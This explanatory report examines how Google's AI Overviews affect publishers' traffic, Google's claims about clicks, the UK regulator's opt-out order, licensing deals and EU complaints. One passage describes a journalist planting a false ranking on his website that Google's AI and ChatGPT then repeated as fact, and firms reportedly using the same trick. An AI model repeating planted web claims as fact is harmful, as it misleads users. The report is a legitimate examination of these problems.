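The average small site has lost half of its visitors from Google, although total clicks haven't changed. Small sites had so few of those clicks that their loss alone would have lowered the total by only 5%, which Google might still have called relatively stable. So Reid's claim and the owners' accounts can both be true, and her figure wouldn't show a collapse among independent publishers if there were one.

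The experiment gives some reason to doubt Reid's explanation for the stable total. Her account suggests that people would search less without AI Overviews, but hiding them didn't change how often people searched. Still, the chatbot users took about five months to change their habits, so a two-week experiment could easily miss such an effect.

### Are the remaining clicks better?

Reid also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, which are visits where the person doesn't quickly return to the results. More recently, she has argued that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", where someone picks up a fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*. If so, publishers would lose less than the raw numbers suggest, since a reader who leaves at once is unlikely to subscribe or buy anything.

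Agarwal and Sen tested this by looking at what people did after they clicked. If AI Overviews mainly removed bounce clicks, people who couldn't see the overviews should have made more of those clicks. The two groups were about equally likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the pages they visited. Time on a page is hard to measure accurately, but the other two measures support the same conclusion. This is good evidence that the visits lost to AI Overviews were about as valuable as the ones that remained, though it doesn't show whether clicks across the whole of Google improved over a year, as Reid claimed.

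### What Google has released

Reid's post contained no charts, totals or search counts, and it didn't make clear whether clicks to YouTube counted as clicks to websites. When SparkToro published its 2026 figures, Search Engine Journal reported that Google had released no data to support either the claim of a stable total or the claim about bounce clicks. Xu and colleagues noted that Google also doesn't publish its criteria for showing an AI Overview. In their 2026 test of 55,393 trending searches, 64.7% of questions produced one, compared with 9.5% of other searches.

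The click figures that Google added to Search Console in December 2026 show each owner only their own site, so they can't be used to check a claim about total clicks. For that, outsiders would need yearly counts of clicks to websites Google doesn't own, broken down by site size, and the share of visitors who quickly went back. Google may already have a much larger version of Agarwal and Sen's comparison from its own pre-launch experiments.

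## Germain's argument that AI answers undermine the open web

Germain made his case at length on On Point on 27 May 2026, eight days after Google announced its new search box. He argued that AI answers are removing the reason to publish on the open web, and that readers will get a narrower range of information and check less of it.

| Step in the argument | Observed or forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Websites let Google copy their pages and get visitors in return | Observed |
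| AI answers keep the copying and reduce the visits | Observed for clicks per search |
| Sites that can't charge readers close | Observed at a few sites, otherwise a forecast |
| Very large numbers of people lose their jobs | Forecast |
| New publishers start on social media instead of building websites | Mostly a forecast |
| Readers get one company's summary and do less checking | Partly observed, since people click less, but the loss of checking is an inference |

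The later steps of Germain's argument depend less on the earlier ones than he implied. A site can lose half its visitors and survive, and a reader who doesn't click through from an AI answer may not have checked sources before AI answers either.

### The broken exchange

Germain described the new exchange as one where "Google scrapes your information free, and you get maybe nothing at all". The think tank Brookings describes the original exchange similarly but dates its problems earlier. It reports that within about a decade, search had become publishers' main source of revenue, even though Google was crawling their sites at a greater rate than it returned traffic. On that account, AI answers worsened an exchange that was already shifting in Google's favour.

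Google's reply, which Germain said he had heard many times, is that it isn't getting rid of links and loves sending people to other websites. In December 2026 it gave figures to support this, saying that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week" (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Google added that half of the sites that appear in those features every day get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall.

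Neither figure shows that the exchange is intact. Google didn't say how many clicks the same searches would have produced without an AI answer. The average for Search overall is also easy to beat, because it includes links far down the page that hardly anybody clicks, yet half of the sites didn't beat it. The publishing consultant Wilson-Beales found that Google's claim wasn't true of most of the sites he checked, though he warned that they weren't a fair sample. Google's AI features had shown links to all of them more often, but click-through rates had fallen for most.

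However, publishers do get some clicks from Google's AI features, so Germain's "maybe" was a sensible hedge. One site that left those features as a test estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*).

Fortune (2025) reported that Google wrote in a court filing that "the open web is already in rapid decline", a few months after its executive Nick Fox said on a podcast that the web was thriving. In the filing, Google was arguing that a break-up of its advertising business would speed up the decline and hurt publishers. Google had a reason to say each thing, so although the filing seems to support Germain, both statements are weak evidence.

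### Who is driving the change

On Point also played Germain a clip of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. An interviewer from The Verge had asked Pichai about Roger Lynch, who runs the magazine publisher Condé Nast. Lynch had told his teams to plan as if they would get no visitors from search, because search traffic had fallen by more than they forecast three years in a row. Pichai answered that people now look for podcasts and other users' posts and hold conversations with AI products. He said Google and publishers both have to adapt, as they did when people moved to mobile phones.

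Germain called this "a little absurd". In his view, Google is changing people's habits, and people use AI Overviews because Google puts them at the top of the world's most popular information tool. He also pointed out that Google had lost a US lawsuit over an illegal monopoly, which makes its users' behaviour a poor guide to what they would choose.

There is evidence for both Germain's view and Pichai's. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, few participants noticed when their AI Overviews disappeared, and participants didn't search any less, which is hard to reconcile with strong demand for the feature. But people who took up chatbots were already using search engines less before Google released AI Overviews. Pichai is probably right that Google was responding to a real change in behaviour, but Germain is right that it then gave AI answers to a great many people who hadn't asked for them.

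### Which sites would survive

Germain thinks businesses with a loyal audience and something worth paying for have a chance. Anyone else, he said, "is going out of business". He thinks this is partly why more sites have put up paywalls, since adverts shown to visitors from Google no longer bring in enough.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, sees the paywalls differently. On the AI Inside podcast in June 2026, she described publishers who add a paywall and then notice their traffic has dropped. "Yes, yes, that is what will happen if you charge," she said, according to PPC Land. This is a fair warning against blaming AI for every loss, but it doesn't explain what happened to HouseFresh, which earns its money from commissions. A paywall wouldn't help such a site much either, because few people would subscribe to read about air purifiers, which they may buy once in several years.

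Reid's more hopeful argument is that personalised results can send people to a wider range of sources. She said people who type the same few keywords all get the same large outlets. If Google knows more about what someone wants, she argued, it can send them to a local journalist or a reviewer who cares about the environment. Google also lets people choose Preferred Sources, whose links are labelled in AI answers. People had chosen more than 345,000 sources by June, and Google says a labelled link is twice as likely to get a click.

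That last figure probably exaggerates the label's effect, because people label the sites they already like. PPC Land made the related objection that the feature rewards publishers whose readers will go into Google's settings for them, which doesn't help a site still looking for readers. HouseFresh is the kind of specialist Reid had in mind, but its clicks kept falling even when Google showed it more often.

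Germain's forecast of job losses is the weakest part of his case. He said that "tens of thousands, hundreds of thousands, maybe millions" of people would lose their jobs. The top of that range is about a hundred times the bottom, and he gave no source, country or period. The film site Ready Steady Cut let about 20 writers go. At that rate, 500 sites would have to make cuts to eliminate 10,000 jobs, and 50,000 sites to eliminate a million. The lower figure is easy to believe, but the higher one would need evidence from far more publishers than have told their stories.

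The experts Germain consulted disagreed about the scale of the harm to websites. Some accepted his term "extinction event", but one found it melodramatic and preferred "decimation".

Germain also predicted that people who would once have started a website will start a social media channel instead. He regards this as a loss because only a particular kind of material does well on social media. The owners of The Planet D turned to YouTube when their blog failed, but they were established publishers rather than new ones. Pichai would say that audiences had moved to video and podcasts anyway. AI answers and a change in audience habits would both lead to more channels and fewer websites, so counting them couldn't show which cause mattered more.

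### What readers lose

Germain conceded that an AI answer is often more useful than a web page that makes people hunt for one fact. He also accepted that a website was never trustworthy just because Google had sent someone to it. But he complained that AI states wrong information as confidently as the accurate information around it, and that people seem to trust AI answers more than they trusted web pages.

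To show that AI answers are easy to manipulate, Germain described publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Google objected that nobody searches for this, but Germain said he had found a supplement company and a Turkish hair-transplant clinic using the same trick to influence answers to questions people do ask.

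The programme's host, Meghna Chakrabarti, asked AI Mode a harder question on air, which was whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy. It listed arguments on each side, which she found very basic, and suggested further questions. The first argument that the rulings did harm had only one link beside it, to Instagram, although a list at the side of the page included The Washington Post and the National Constitution Center.

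Germain connected this to Google's power. Google now words its own answers to questions about the Supreme Court instead of just sending people to other sites, and it has commercial and political reasons to sound neutral. Reid told AI Inside that Google designs AI Overviews to give several views on contested questions, with links to each. Chakrabarti's answer did give both sides, but a reader who didn't follow the links would have had no way to tell whether it presented them well.

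Germain and Reid also disagree about personalisation. Reid sees it as the way a specialist reaches the right reader. Germain worries that two people will no longer see the same page, and so will have less of a shared picture of the world.

The claim that people will check less has the least direct support. Germain mentioned research in which people who use AI more often did worse at tasks that need critical thinking, but he named no study. The reason could also be that people who find those tasks difficult use AI more. On Point also interviewed Tina Grotzer, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, who explained that people remember what they had to work for. That matters to someone studying the Voting Rights Act but hardly at all to someone looking up a shop's opening hours.

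Germain wasn't sure how this would turn out. He said people have always adapted to technology and that anyone who wants to stand out will have to develop skills beyond what AI provides. But he was scared of the period before "we figure it all out".

### How others describe AI Overviews

Germain describes the change in a way that is partly typical of journalists. *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026), from Australia's ADM+S Centre, summarises a study of more than 600 English-language articles about AI Overviews, published over one year by Google, technology journalists and SEO writers. Google presented AI Overviews as a seamless improvement that saves effort. Journalists wrote about misinformation and hidden sources, often with comic examples such as the advice to put glue on pizza. SEO writers worried that websites would become less visible, but they were also learning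 how to get their pages into AI answers.

Germain's view of accuracy is close to the journalists', and his hot dog article follows their comic tradition. On traffic he is closer to the SEO writers, partly because of his sources. Lily Ray, the SEO specialist he had interviewed about CNET, gave him the tip that led to the hot dog test. But he doesn't share the SEO writers' interest in working with the new system, and he goes further than either group in connecting lost visits to what people will know.

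The study found that this coverage largely left out ordinary users' experiences. Germain often talks about users, but On Point offered little evidence from them beyond Chakrabarti's own searches. The study compares how people describe AI Overviews, so it can't show whose description is right. The centre's summary also takes a side, accusing Google of masking a shift in who controls information.

### The UK opt-out

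Until 2026, sites had no good way to stay out of AI Overviews without damaging their place in ordinary search. In February, Google's Sulina Connal told publishers that separating the two would be a "huge engineering project", as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*.

On 3 June the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI answers and from AI training, without pushing down their ordinary links in return. Google must also credit publishers with clear links. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) uses "publisher" for anyone who makes content available on the web, so a one-person blog has the same right as a national newspaper. The order covers content available to people in Britain, Fortune (2026) reported, but Google had released its opt-out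 control to all websites worldwide by 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

The opt-out control is a single switch in Search Console, and PPC Land reported that Google includes every site unless the owner changes it. Google explained in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that a site that opts out gets no visits from AI features. Owners can't leave AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* that control over individual pages should follow by 3 March 2027. Owners may not get control over individual features, because the CMA saw no convincing case for requiring anything finer than page-level control.

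A small site can use the opt-out, but it has little reason to expect more visitors as a result. People clicked more when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews entirely, but when a single site opts out, the answer stays at the top of the page and, as Search Engine Land pointed out, Google draws its material from another site instead.

If the site that estimated its AI clicks at 21% opted out and lost them all, it would keep 790 of every 1,000 clicks, and its ordinary links would have to bring in about 27% more to make up the loss. Southern reported a possible increase in clicks on those links. Wilson-Beales called a site's AI clicks the traffic "exposed" by opting out rather than the traffic it would lose, since some of those readers may arrive through an ordinary link instead.

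Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" until Google showed publishers their clicks from AI search. Google began doing so on 1 December, so most publishers no longer have that reason to wait. The smallest sites may still have to guess, because Google's report doesn't appear for sites with too little data.

Another CMA rule, Google's new duty to rank results fairly, might matter more to small sites. Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail told a conference that under this rule, a publisher's page should appear above the AI Overview when it is the most relevant result (Tobitt, 2026, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*). This is one publisher's reading, but if it is correct, small sites would benefit without having to negotiate or opt out.

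### Payments for some publishers

Google also announced its first AI-related payments to news publishers in December 2025, and the Financial Times joined the pilot the following February. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Google was offering confidential deals to most major UK news publishers. In return, Google would be able to use their content for AI training, as source material for AI answers and in AI Mode.

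Ponsford's title comes from an industry source's comparison. Publishers might get better terms if they all refused, but if one refuses alone, its competitors get the money and whatever traffic there is. So each has a reason to sign, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

Tobitt wrote that Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opt out of AI Overviews. That would make refusing even harder. The CMA had said the opt-out would give publishers more bargaining power in such deals, but if the report is right, using it could end the negotiations.

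Germain's phrase "maybe nothing at all" is out of date for the publishers that have signed deals. It fits small independent sites better, since the reported offers are for major news organisations and the CMA's order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The regulator said it would bring forward measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value" if they proved necessary. Until it does, a site such as HouseFresh can withhold its reviews from Google's AI answers but can't make Google pay for them.

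### Complaints in the European Union

Independent publishers have been more directly involved in the European case. In July 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that AI Overviews were taking traffic, readers and revenue from publishers. The Alliance said most publishers couldn't keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from Google's search results, CJR reported. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation of AI Overviews and AI Mode that year, according to the Chinese trade report *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (CBINEWS, 2026).

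An alliance can bring a complaint on behalf of sites that can't afford competition lawyers, but the complaint doesn't help them unless the Commission acts on it. Google's worldwide opt-out has since resolved the Alliance's objection about being forced to take part, but it doesn't restore the lost readers and revenue.
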